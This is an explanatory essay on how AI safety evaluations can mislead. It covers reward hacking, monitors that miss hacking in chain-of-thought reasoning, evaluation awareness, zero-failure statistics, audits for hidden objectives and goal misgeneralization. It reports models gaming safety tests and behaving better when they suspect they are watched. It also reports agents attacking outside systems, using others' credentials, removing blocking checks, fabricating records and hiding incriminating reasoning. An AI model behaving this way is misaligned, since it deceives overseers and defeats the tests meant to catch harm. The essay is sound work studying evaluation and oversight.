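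Both groups learned to hack during training, but this comparison shows that they generalized differently from it. Showing that a model depends on the prompt requires changing the prompt while keeping the model the same. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) interprets inoculation prompting as teaching a different association between prompts and behaviour. If that is right, misbehaviour should return when the inoculation prompt is used again.

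*Countdown-Code* (2026) reports that two small models trained with an extra sentence alongside the task hacked at rates near 100%, but almost never hacked when researchers removed the sentence at test time. The hacking therefore depended on the prompt.

Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, tested whether misbehaviour outside the trained task also depended on the prompt. They trained GPT-4.1 to give false answers to trivia questions, under a prompt that told it to lie about trivia and be truthful about everything else, and then asked it unrelated questions. With the training prompt restored, 11.6% of its answers were misaligned if GPT-4.1 had written the training answers, and 21.6% if another model had written them.

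A restored prompt that tells a model to lie might cause some of this even without the training. In a better-controlled experiment, the researchers trained GPT-4.1 to write insecure code under the prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant". Afterwards, the model gave misaligned answers even under a harmless prompt such as "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI". The same prompt had no such effect on the original GPT-4.1 or on a version trained to write secure code, so the training must have created the dependency.

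The random seed also affected which prompts mattered. Dubiński and colleagues trained ten copies of GPT-4.1 on data that included answers matching Hitler's biography, again with an inoculation prompt. Inoculation suppressed the Hitler persona in nine copies when there was no system prompt, the standing instruction that precedes a conversation. With the system prompt "When roleplaying, be funny!", some copies never called themselves Hitler and others did so up to 90% of the time.

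These experiments by Dubiński and colleagues used supervised training on example answers, whereas MacDiarmid's team and Jose and Stastny used reinforcement learning. GPT-4.1 misbehaved less when trained on its own answers, a method closer to reinforcement learning. So a hidden dependency on the prompt probably explains part of the result in the reinforcement-learning studies, but this has not been established. Repeating their misbehaviour tests with the training prompt restored would help to settle this.

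### Does reading the transcript solve the problem?

An evaluator can often read an agent's transcript, which records its actions and sometimes the reasoning it wrote along the way. Many differences in how agents reach their scores are visible there. Thaman found exploits by using rules to search action logs, and METR detected Sol's cheating even though it could not be seen in the final score.

Written reasoning can also help distinguish motives that lead to the same action. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An agent might do this to steal the answers or to learn how its work would be scored. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concludes that the agents seemed mainly interested in how the scorer worked. This conclusion is tentative because the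 investigators spent only six days at OpenAI and had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents they describe as often unreliable.

A model's reasoning is a less complete record of its exploits than its actions are. Thaman found an explicit rationale in 72% of the exploits by models that display their reasoning. The models often described the exploit as efficient, for instance because reading a summary file would be faster than searching the logs. The other 28% had no stated rationale, so an evaluator who read only the reasoning would have missed them. The rules detected them from the actions, but rules can only detect the kinds of exploit they cover.

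The written reasoning can be even less informative after training on a faulty reward. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) describes models that hacked at least 59% of the time on coding and at least 93% on two other kinds of task. Other language models, acting as monitors, read this reasoning and mostly failed to identify the hacking, scoring at best 0.34 on a measure with a maximum of 1. A stronger monitor improved two such measures by only 0.09 and 0.12 on average. In coding, the monitor succeeded when the reasoning contained a draft solution to check, and did badly when the reasoning shrank to short phrases.

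Training a model to satisfy the monitor can make this worse. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes agents that kept exploiting the scoring under such training while their reasoning came to look harmless, and it recommends keeping a monitor's verdict out of the reward. METR likewise credits OpenAI for avoiding training against the written reasoning. Sol's misconduct was fairly overt, which made METR more confident in OpenAI's ability to detect worse problems. METR says it could become more worried if later models showed much less misconduct, because they might have learned to evade detection.

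Asking the model directly about hacking was a poor way to predict how it would generalize. In a second experiment, Jose and Stastny first trained Llama on about 56,000 artificial documents that presented reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour. When questioned, the model approved of hacking more than before, even when challenged. But after it learned to hack, its misbehaviour scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55, higher than in any run without the documents.

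Cherep and colleagues consider reading a small sample of transcripts good practice but insufficient, because it is unsystematic and people tend to find what they expect. Reading every transcript would fix the sampling but would still cover only the situations in the test. Several of the models trained by Dubiński and colleagues gave almost no misaligned answers under ordinary prompts but misbehaved when the researchers changed the prompt, so reading all the ordinary transcripts would have revealed almost nothing wrong.

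## What can a good safety-test result hide?

A safety test gives a model chances to do something harmful or forbidden and counts how often it does. The score, like a set of transcripts, covers only the situations in the test. Two models can both finish with no failures, one because it follows the restriction and the other because it detects signs of a test.

### What zero failures can rule out

Suppose a model fails in a share p of the situations from which a test draws. The chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest failure rate that a clean result leaves open at 95% confidence:

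$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

For 3,000 trials the limit is about 0.1%, so a model that handles a million such tasks a day could still fail 1,000 times a day. The trials also have to be independent. If the 3,000 runs are 100 repeats of 30 scenarios, and the model always does the same thing in a given scenario, the test amounts to 30 trials and the limit is nearly 10%.

The limit applies only to situations drawn in the same way as those in the test. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a report on the model's tests and risks, includes an example from Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception. Apollo gave Astra a simulated research task about the welfare of AI models. Astra falsified no data labels in 20,000 runs where the prompt explained what harm inaccurate data would do, so the formula gives a limit of 0.015%. It falsified labels in 17 of 10,000 baseline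 runs, a rate of 0.17%, or about 11 times the limit.

Two cybersecurity tests of Astra differed even more. OpenAI gave it extremely hard problems and planted honeypots in the surrounding systems, traps that offered an easier but forbidden way to get the answer. Astra never attacked them, while its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 55.4% of runs. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) then simulated difficult cybersecurity tests in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra took malicious actions against outside targets, such as trying to get harmful code into other people's software, in 60 of 499 runs. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500. OpenAI warns that Astra's honeypot result doesn't establish that it would respect every boundary in real use.

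A test may also stop too early. Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* describes a November 2026 paper in which Anthropic argues that single-prompt tests and refusal rates may not show how a model behaves as a conversation develops. A model that refuses a request at first may agree after the user rephrases it several times.

### Recognising a test and acting on it

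More varied situations would help with these gaps, but not if every situation contains the same signs of a test, such as implausible data or an obstacle that looks planted. A model may then recognize that it is probably being tested, which is called evaluation awareness. This recognition undermines the result only if the model would have acted differently had it believed the situation was real.

In the Astra card, OpenAI similarly distinguishes metagaming, where a model reasons about how someone will grade, reward or monitor it, from oversight gaming, where the model acts on that reasoning in a way that undermines what the test result should mean.

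Let a be the share of test runs in which the model believes that it is being tested, and b the share of real tasks in which it believes this. Let f with subscript T be its failure rate when it believes this, and f with subscript U its failure rate otherwise. If the situations are alike in every other way, the failure rates F in use and in the test differ by

$$F_{\text{use}} - F_{\text{test}} = (a-b)\,(f_U - f_T)$$

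Awareness misleads the evaluator only if both brackets are non-zero. Suppose a model never fails when it suspects a test and fails 2% of the time otherwise. If it suspects a test in 95% of test runs and 5% of real tasks, its failure rate is 0.1% in the test and 1.9% in use. If suspicion made the model more careless instead, the second bracket would be negative and the model would fail more often in the test than in use.

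The share b need not be small. AISI notes that in earlier incidents, models from other developers wrongly stated that parts of a real environment were simulated, then went beyond their authorised targets. A model that misbehaves only when it thinks its environment is simulated can therefore still do harm in a real one.

Estimating a is difficult. The usual method is to count how often a model mentions a test in its written reasoning. In Apollo's tests, Astra mentioned being tested in 41.1% of samples at one high reasoning setting and 50.6% at the highest. Apollo concluded that, given this much awareness of being tested and only three days of testing, the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence for or against Astra's alignment.

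Such counts can be too low. *Value Leakage* (2026) found more signs of awareness in the raw reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 than in the summaries users normally see. Anthropic reports in its June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5 that the model showed significant awareness of tests and reasoning about grading, which it did not always put into words.

Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, looked for unspoken awareness of being evaluated in six openly available models. They compared each model's activations on 16 pairs of prompts. One prompt in each pair told the model it was talking to a real user, and the other told it that it was talking to an AI evaluator. The difference in activations gave them a direction along which they could score new prompts. At the best layer, a prompt from an honesty test scored as more like an evaluation than a real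 user's prompt more than 70% of the time for every model. But a second model, used as a judge, found no sign of awareness in at least 93.9% of the answers, and the internal score hardly predicted which answers would show any.

That doesn't prove that the models represented being tested without mentioning it. Test questions and real users' messages differ in style and subject, so a network could separate them by those features alone. When Heidari and colleagues pushed the activations of several models towards the evaluator side, the models mentioned tests more often. This links the direction to what the models wrote about testing, but the experiment didn't measure whether they behaved better.

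Stated awareness has risen in several families of models. Anthropic reports significantly more of it in Claude Sonnet 5 than in earlier models. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost none to near the American level within a few months. Apollo Research and OpenAI found in September 2025 that stated awareness became more common during training meant to reduce covert misbehaviour. In a March 2026 follow-up, OpenAI reported that reasoning about grading and oversight also grew during capabilities training, so the rise isn't only a side effect of safety training.

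### Changing what the model believes

An experimenter can test whether awareness affects conduct by keeping the task the same and changing what the model believes about it. The simplest way is to tell the model that it is being tested. The LessWrong post *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) did this with a honeypot task on which two of Anthropic's models often cheated, adding one line that said the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.1's cheating barely changed, from 57% to 53% of runs, while that of its successor, Fable 5.2, fell from 34% to 7%.

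The author calls the result tentative. It comes from one environment, and the added line was the change that had seemed most telling in earlier work, so the effect may be smaller elsewhere. But a second observation supports it. Across the author's honeypots, Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs, while Claude Opus 5.5, the next most honest model, cheated in about 30%. Yet Fable 5.2 also cheated on an ordinary programming task whose scoring happened to have flaws, and the author's impression is that it exploits weak grading about as much as Opus 5.5 does. Someone who compared the two models only on honeypots would probably overestimate how much more honest Fable 5.2 is.

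*Value Leakage* used a similar note to study how much models' own values bias their answers. In one task, the note reduced the bias of almost all the models and led them to mention testing more often. The paper takes this as evidence that silent awareness had not caused the original bias, because a model that already assumed it was being tested should not have reacted to the note. But a model that only vaguely suspected a test might still have reacted.

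A test result can also depend on whether a model believes it is being monitored. In *AI models can answer differently when told they are being watched*, Fadelli reports on an experiment in which ten models chose between following a rule and expressing a value such as sympathy. Averaged over 32 values, the models followed the rule more often when told that someone might monitor their answers, by about 5 to 50 percentage points depending on the model. The researchers worded the rule differently for each value, so it is hard to tell how much of the variation between values comes from the wording. Choosing between two written options is also very different from acting in a real system.

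Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, made the largest comparison of test results with real use. They tested how six models respond to warnings and restrictions during a task, and compared the results with similar moments in anonymised records of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Unexpectedly, all six models did worse in the test than in use, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). The models mentioned being tested in 57.0% to 83.7% of test runs, but in only 4.6% to 23.5% of real cases.

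The models' guesses about the test's purpose seem to have mattered more than whether they recognised it as a test. When they correctly guessed that they should respect the warning, they succeeded 61.3% of the time, compared with only 22.8% when they guessed that the test was about resisting malicious instructions planted in the environment. Presumably they mistook the warning for one of those planted instructions, which they would have been right to ignore.

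Those two figures are only correlational, so Hsu and Arnesen also changed the prompt. Telling a model that it was being tested had no significant effect. Telling it the correct purpose raised success substantially, and telling it the wrong purpose lowered it. This is good evidence that a model's belief about the purpose affects its behaviour, but weaker evidence that it explains the whole gap between test and use, because the researchers could match test cases to real ones only roughly.

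This study's test is called Respecting Warnings, and the Astra card includes results from a test of the same name. At the highest reasoning setting, Sol tried to get round the barrier in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. If the gap between test and real use holds for these models, both would do this less often in comparable real work. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (December 2026) adds that models with better test scores still tended to do better in use. The test may therefore rank models correctly even if its rates are too high.

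Researchers can also edit a model's activations to suppress its internal signs of awareness that it is being tested. *Evaluation Awareness*, a set of unofficial notes on Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the edited model cooperated more with human misuse, but that the edits had limited effects on deception and power-seeking. *Claude Opus 4.6*, by thezvi, quotes a similar result from the Opus 4.6 card. In Claude Opus 4.7, however, the same kind of edit raised deceptive behaviour more sharply than in earlier models. The effect of awareness therefore depends on the model and the behaviour, so a developer can't assume that one model's result holds for the next.

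### How much could behavioural tests ever verify?

*On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) treats the problem formally. An alignment hypothesis specifies how a model would behave in every possible situation, including when it notices a signal that is more common in tests than elsewhere. A test verifies a hypothesis only if no other hypothesis would produce the same distribution of test results. If the model can respond to the signal, there is always another hypothesis that would, because a policy could comply when the signal is present and do something else when it is absent. Passing the test therefore shows that the model has one of the policies that comply under test conditions, but not which one, much as equal returns left open whether a maze agent followed the floor or the pill.

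To show that such policies exist, Santos-Grueiro trained a small model, Llama-3.2-3B, to comply when the prompt openly signalled a test. It complied perfectly in those cases but less reliably when the prompt only implied a test. Ordinary training on examples produced this gap without any hostile prompting.

The result depends on several premises, some of which evaluators can influence. One is that some signal differs between tests and real use. If evaluators drew their cases at random from real tasks and the model couldn't tell the tests from real use, it would have no such signal to act on. The result also shows only that a conditional policy is possible, not how likely training is to produce one. The Llama model behaved conditionally because someone trained it to.

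Verification is also a very strict standard, since a single rival hypothesis defeats it, even one that differs only in a situation nobody will ever meet. A developer needs much less to estimate how often a model will fail in ordinary use. A random sample of real tasks bounds that rate, though it gives little information about rare situations in which a failure would be catastrophic. Santos-Grueiro accepts that tests can find failures and measure compliance within the conditions tested.

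### Tests made from real use

Developers have tried to remove the signal by building tests from real conversations. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by OpenAI researchers, describes a way to do this before release. Models showed signs of awareness of being tested about as often in the simulations as in real use, unlike in traditional tests. When the rate of a kind of misbehaviour changed by at least half between models, the simulation predicted the new rate better than the previous model's rate did in 8 of 11 cases, and better than a set of deliberately difficult prompts did in 4 of 4. These results are encouraging, but a method no better than using the previous model's rate would win at least 8 of 11 comparisons by chance about 11% of the time.

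OpenAI used this approach on Astra with 54,218 tasks from its employees' use of Codex. It kept the earlier part of each conversation, had Astra and Sol each write a new final turn, and used another language model to simulate the tools' responses. A monitor then graded misbehaviour from 0 to 4, where level 3 covers actions a user would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking.

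| Result on the same tasks | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Flags at level 3 or above | 73 (0.135%) | 34 (0.063%) |
| Tasks flagged at level 1 or 2 | 19.46% | 13.62% |
| Runs with stated evaluation awareness | 2.8% | 9.6% |

At Astra's rate of 0.063%, a test of 3,000 such tasks would have had about a 15% chance of producing no serious flags.

Astra had fewer flags but also recognized the simulation more often, so OpenAI repeated the comparison on tasks where neither model's output mentioned a test. Astra still had about 57% fewer level-3 flags, compared with 53% overall. Stated awareness therefore doesn't explain the improvement, although unstated awareness could. The simulation was also imperfect. Given a real continuation and Astra's simulated one, another model picked the simulated one as real 42.6% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if it couldn't tell them apart.

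Some of the drop in flags could also come from how OpenAI judged misbehaviour. It used the models' written reasoning, and it reports in the same card that Astra's reasoning is less likely than Sol's to include incriminating information. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the short summary published with the model, reports that Astra had roughly half as many serious flags but does not mention that Astra showed more evaluation awareness.

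Behaviour in use is the most direct evidence, but any harm has already happened by the time it is observed. After a model misbehaved on long tasks in an internal trial, OpenAI paused the trial and built new tests from the failures. OpenAI says that improvement on these tests led to safer behaviour once the model was back in use. This supports the case for realistic tests, although OpenAI changed other safeguards at the same time. Anthropic has raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low" because of events outside its planned tests. Its August 2026 Risk Report discusses how incidents during cybersecurity evaluations made it less certain.

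### Auditing with more than behaviour

Santos-Grueiro's result assumes that the evaluator can observe only the model's behaviour. Auditors may also have its weights and training data. In a 2025 experiment at Anthropic, Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit known biases in the program that scored its answers, and to conceal that objective. Four teams that didn't know the objective tried to find it. The three that succeeded had access to the weights and training data, while the fourth could only query the model. With one model and four teams, the experiment can't separate the effect of access from differences in skill, but it shows that auditors can uncover an objective a model has learned to hide.

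In later audits, OpenAI has looked for misconduct in general by giving AI agents a large computing budget to search for a model's failures. According to Infobae, these agents found models that used other people's credentials, removed checks that blocked their progress and fabricated records without telling the user. An adversarial search can find failures that a fixed test misses, but it can't be used to estimate how often a model fails in ordinary use, because the auditor picks situations that are likely to go wrong.

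Outside auditors are starting to get more than query access. In November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo, METR and two other organisations. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi welcomes the agreements but considers them short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive had promised. A team of six from Apollo will spend four months inside the company, with access to training data, checkpoints and monitoring systems. It will assess whether training gave the models an incentive to subvert their developers' intentions, and whether they have done so in tests or internal use. Apollo may publish unfavourable findings, but OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential evidence.

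## When does a high score rule out the wrong dependency?

A high enough score can sometimes settle which inputs an agent relies on, which reduces the access auditors need. Suppose an agent in the T-shaped maze meets all four combinations of floor and pill equally often and misses the pill in 1% of episodes. Its failure rates in the four mazes then add up to 4%. Swapping the floor can therefore change its probability of going left by at most four percentage points, and moving the pill must change it by at least 96, so the score alone shows that the agent doesn't follow the floor.

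This works because the test includes every combination. Two theorems by researchers at Google DeepMind support much stronger conclusions from good performance across a wide enough range of conditions.

### Low regret under every change

An agent's regret is the amount by which its expected return falls short of the best possible in the same setting:

$$\delta = \mathbb{E}^{\pi^*}[U] - \mathbb{E}^{\pi}[U]$$

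Here U is the utility, which serves as the return, π is the agent's policy and π* is an optimal policy. A hard setting lowers every agent's return, but an optimal agent still has zero regret in it.

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, prove that an agent with low regret under a large enough set of changes must have learned a causal model of its environment. A causal model specifies which variables influence which, and how probable each outcome is if someone sets a variable directly. The changes include fixing a variable, shifting an object's position, swapping a variable's two values, and mixtures that choose between such changes at random. The agent knows which change or mixture applies but can't retrain.

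If the agent is optimal under all these changes, its choices determine the exact causal model of the variables that influence the utility. If its regret is small but not zero, its choices determine an approximate model, whose error grows in proportion to the regret. Conversely, an accurate causal model is enough to work out a low-regret policy.

The proof looks for the point at which the agent switches from one choice to another. As an invented example, suppose the pill is invisible, lies on each side equally often, and is on the left in 80% of mazes with grass. An investigator wants to know whether the grass causes this. Let p be the probability that the pill is on the left after an experimenter lays grass by hand. The experimenter then moves the pill to the right with probability 1 − q. The agent knows q but not whether the pill has moved. Going left succeeds with probability qp and going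 right with probability 1 − qp, so an optimal agent switches from right to left at

$$q^* = \frac{1}{2p}$$

If grass influences the pill's side, p is 0.8 and the agent switches at q = 0.625. If a hidden common cause determines both the floor and the pill's side, laying grass by hand does not affect the pill's side. Then p is 0.5, and the agent should go right for every q below 1. The investigator can work out p from the switching point, then repeat the procedure with sand to see whether the floor makes a difference.

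An agent with the wrong explanation loses nothing in ordinary mazes, where both explanations imply going left on grass, but it does lose under the mixtures. If the floor has no influence and the agent still switches at 0.625, its success rate just above that point is about 31% instead of 69%. With regret of at most 0.05 everywhere, the agent can switch only where the two choices differ by no more than 0.05. If the true p is 0.8, the investigator's estimate must then lie between 0.76 and 0.84.

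The theorem depends on several assumptions:

- The agent's choice doesn't affect the variables that determine its utility. This excludes most reinforcement learning, where actions change what happens next, although Richens and Everitt expect the result to extend to it.
- The best policy depends on how the environment's variables are distributed. The original maze fails this condition, because going to a visible pill is best in every mix of mazes and requires no causal model.
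- Regret is low under every such change to every variable, including hidden ones, under all mixtures of changes, and when the agent loses some of its inputs.
- The variables include all common causes, and the investigator knows the utility function.

There are also exceptions in finely tuned environments, for instance where a variable affects only how widely the utility varies and not its average.

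### Low failure rates on every goal

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, vary the agent's goals instead of its environment, and their theorem covers agents whose actions change the world. Each goal is a sequence of up to n sub-goals, such as reaching a certain state, or a choice between such sequences. The agent has a failure rate of at most δ if, for every goal, its probability of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible. Its policy then determines the probability P of each transition between states, with an error of at most

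$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

For P = 0.3, a failure rate of 10% and n = 101, the error is at most 0.07. Even with a failure rate of 90%, a large enough n makes the error arbitrarily small. The theorem assumes a finite environment with fixed rules, at least two actions, and every state reachable from every other. It also assumes that the agent sees the full state and acts deterministically. A later paper, *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026), relaxes these last two conditions.

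The proof again uses a switching point. Suppose a door opens with probability 0.3 at each push, and the agent will push it ten times. The agent meets its goal if it presses button A first and the door then opens at most r times, or if it presses button B first and the door then opens more than r times. The chance of at most two openings is 38%, and the chance of at most three is 65%, so an optimal agent presses B when r is 2 and A when r is 3. An investigator who sees this switch can conclude that the door's probability of opening is between about 0.26 and 0.36. A single goal would give only one of these limits, so the proof needs a variety of goals.

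The agent must also look more than one step ahead. Richens and colleagues prove that an agent's policy may reveal nothing about the transition probabilities if the agent is optimal only for one-step goals. But the agent doesn't have to be good at everything. In an experiment with 20 states and five actions, their agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem gave no guarantee. The recovered models were still accurate on average, and they were more accurate for agents that could handle longer goals.

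Testing an agent on many goals can't replace testing it in many environments. Richens and colleagues point out that an agent can plan for any goal without knowing which of two simultaneous features influences the other, but it needs that knowledge to adapt to changed environments. Similarly, an agent could succeed at every goal in T-shaped mazes where floor and pill agree, and still behave in any way at all in mazes where they disagree.

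### How far real tests fall short

Ordinary benchmarks are far from meeting these conditions. An experimenter can leave a two-valued variable alone, swap its values or fix it at either one, so ten such variables allow about a million combinations of changes, not counting mixtures. Measuring regret also requires knowing the best possible return after each change, and an average over all the changes can hide a large regret under one of them.

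The theorem does not apply to the Pong agents that collapsed when their opponent stood still, because they had high regret under that single change. They are therefore not a counterexample, even though they scored well in the original game.

Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models in Pieces*, argue that it is unrealistic to expect low failure rates on all goals. They prove that any imperfect agent that chooses by the current state and goal alone, without remembering which sub-goals it has completed, will exceed any given failure rate below 100% on some long enough goal. The proof does not rule out a limit on the failure rate for goals up to a fixed length. Richens and colleagues need only such a limit, and they also allow agents with memory.

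Lu and colleagues instead certify one transition at a time, using goals whose best success rate depends only on that transition. For P = 0.3, n = 100 and a failure rate of 10%, the error is at most about 0.03. Certifying transitions separately suits agents that are good at some things and bad at others, but it requires the true transition probability as an input, so an evaluator can check an agent's knowledge only where the answer is already known.

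### A good model can serve the wrong goal

Even an agent that met all the conditions might not consult its causal model. The theorems show that someone could reconstruct a model from the agent's choices, but Richens and colleagues state that this doesn't establish how the agent uses the model or whether it plans with it.

A correct model of the world doesn't determine an agent's goal either. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves that an agent that understands its world perfectly may still pursue an unintended goal when the same behaviour is always best for both that goal and the intended one in training. For example, a CoinRun agent could know exactly how pits, enemies and coins work and still run past the coin to the end of the level.

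Low regret when the coin is moved would rule out that agent, because regret measures performance against the intended goal. The evidence against the wrong goal is therefore good performance where the two goals conflict. Good performance also implies that the agent has a causal model, but the model alone would not rule out the wrong goal.

An agent with a correct causal model may also depend on cues that don't affect its reward. One of Richens and Everitt's diagrams includes such a cue, which matters to the decision because it indicates a hidden cause of the utility. In the maze where the floor and the invisible pill have a common cause, the best policy is to follow the floor until someone lays a new one by hand, and then to ignore it. The theorem assumes the agent knows about the new floor, but in deployment there may be nobody to tell it.

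If a world model guides an agent, its past behaviour lets us predict only a range of possible behaviours in new environments. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) derive the limits of this range in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*.

### Moving the coin during training

A designer can add some of this variety to training. In *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), an early version of the CoinRun study, Koch, Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in 0%, 2%, 3%, 6% or 11% of the training levels. They then tested each agent on levels where the coin was always placed at random. The more often the coin was placed at random in training, the less often the agents went to the end of the level without getting it.

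*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) reports that goal misgeneralization in CoinRun was prevented when 2% of the levels separated the wrong goal from the right one. That share was not enough in two of the paper's own three mazes. In one, a mouse looked for cheese that was usually in the top-left corner, and in the other, it collected keys to open chests, and the chests were usually plentiful. Ordinary training produced the wrong goal in these mazes until about 10% of the levels separated the two goals. In the third maze, where the cheese usually lay on a dish, about 1% was enough. A designer therefore can't take a safe percentage from one task and apply it to another.

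Abdel Sadek and colleagues explain why a high score may not rule out the wrong goal when the two goals rarely conflict in training. If rewards are scaled so that every return lies between 0 and 1, and the goals conflict in a share α of training levels, an agent that always pursues the wrong goal optimally loses at most α on average. Training that stops at any policy within ε of the best return can therefore produce this agent if α is no larger than ε. The same arithmetic made the pill agent and the floor agent hard to tell apart. This result means only that the wrong goal can survive training.

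The learning process can weaken the signal further. If conflicts occur in 0.1% of levels and each update uses 256 levels, about 77% of updates contain no conflict. A mouse that heads straight for the corner may also rarely reach cheese anywhere else, so it gets little reward to learn from.

The timing of the variety may matter too. Brown and Young trained agents on two goals in turn. When the goals shared a feature, such as a shape, the agents became more strongly drawn to that feature. They were also less drawn to the second goal's new feature than they were when the goals shared nothing. A cue that has been useful from the start might therefore be hard to displace later, although this experiment changed the goals rather than how often two cues agreed.

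### Choosing levels by regret

Instead of waiting for conflicts to turn up, a training program can search for levels where the agent has high regret. The ideal version of this is minimax regret:

$$\min_{\pi}\ \max_{\Lambda}\ G(\pi;\Lambda)$$

G is the regret of policy π averaged over a mix of levels Λ. An imaginary opponent chooses the mix that makes the regret as large as possible, and training adjusts the policy to keep this worst case small. If the mouse ignores the cheese, the opponent chooses mazes where the cheese is away from the corner. An opponent that minimised the return instead might choose mazes with the cheese walled off, from which the mouse would learn nothing. The regret in those mazes is zero, because no policy can do better there.

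Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that this objective rules out serious goal misgeneralization. An agent that sees the whole level could in principle act optimally in every level, so the lowest possible worst-case regret is zero. An agent whose worst-case regret is within ε of zero falls at most ε short of the optimal return in any level, and therefore in any mix of those levels that it meets in deployment. If the agent sees only part of the level, the bound also includes the regret that no single policy could avoid.

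Existing methods only approximate this. They store levels with high estimated regret and train on them, and a more advanced version also edits stored levels to make new ones. In the corner maze, all the versions tested learned the right goal when 1% of the original levels contained a conflict, while ordinary training did not. When regret was calculated exactly, the editing version did very well in all three mazes, even when only 0.001% of levels contained a conflict.

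The designer doesn't need to know in advance what the wrong goal is or which levels expose it, but the program must be able to produce levels in which the goals conflict. If none of the initial levels contained such a conflict, replaying stored levels could not help, and editing helped only if the edits could create one.

The program also needs a good estimate of regret. The practical estimate treats the highest return the agent has achieved so far in a level as the best possible. In the maze with keys and chests, the conflict levels had few chests, so the agent rarely got a high return there by luck. The estimated regret was therefore probably too low in those levels, which mattered most. With this estimate, the editing version did worse than ordinary training.

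Finally, the reward must be correct in the conflict levels. This condition fails when a coding agent is rewarded for passing faulty tests. Exploiting the faults earns the highest reward, so a program that searched for high-regret tasks would select those in which the agent had not yet found an exploit, and train it to find one.

### Is a dependency harmless if it never affects the return?

If deployment presents the same situations as the test, in the same proportions, it doesn't matter which inputs a high-scoring agent relies on, at least for everything the return measures. For example, a Pong agent that will only ever play the scripted opponent can safely watch the opponent's paddle. Lu and colleagues likewise note that an agent can succeed while being completely wrong about parts of the world that it never relies on.

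Deployment can differ from the test. A hospital may buy a new scanner. A driving policy may itself create unfamiliar situations, like the car that waits for its own brake light. Someone may also change the cue on purpose, since anyone who can re-lay the floor can decide where the floor agent goes. The average return offers no protection against such a person, so the relevant figure is the worst-case return.

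Even if conditions don't change, a test can miss conflicts between cues that are rare but very harmful. Suppose the cues disagree in one delivery out of 10,000, and each disagreement loses as much as 20,000 deliveries earn. The average loss per delivery is then twice what a delivery earns, but a test of 3,000 deliveries would probably include no disagreements.

The return may also leave out the harm an agent can do. An agent with the wrong goal can score the same as one that has lost its skill, but Koch and colleagues argue that the agent with the wrong goal can use its abilities to do far more harm. This argument is stronger for an agent that can act widely in the world than for one that can only run and jump.

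### What it costs to remove a shortcut

Removing an agent's dependency on a cue can lower its return if the cue provides information that the agent can't get elsewhere. In another invented maze, agents notice the pill 90% of the time. When they miss it, one agent guesses and another follows the floor. A third agent always follows the floor. The table shows their success rates.

| How often the floor is right | Pill, otherwise guess | Pill, otherwise floor | Floor only |
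|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.95 | 0.999 | 0.99 |
| 90% | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| 50% | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.50 |
| 0% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0 |

Preferring the pill to the floor does not lower the score in any row. Ignoring the floor completely lowers the score by almost five percentage points when the floor is usually right, and raises it only when the floor is wrong more than half the time.

Real cases differ in the same way. Pong agents did about as well without ever seeing their opponent, presumably because the ball's position was enough, but the simulated cars completed far fewer routes without their target points.

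Choosing training levels therefore involves a trade-off. If the floor is right in only half of them, training doesn't reward an agent for learning to use it, and the agent will do worse than necessary if the floor is reliable in deployment. But when the floor is right in 90% of them, the agent that relies on the pill first and the floor as a fallback has the highest return, nine points more than the one that only follows the floor.
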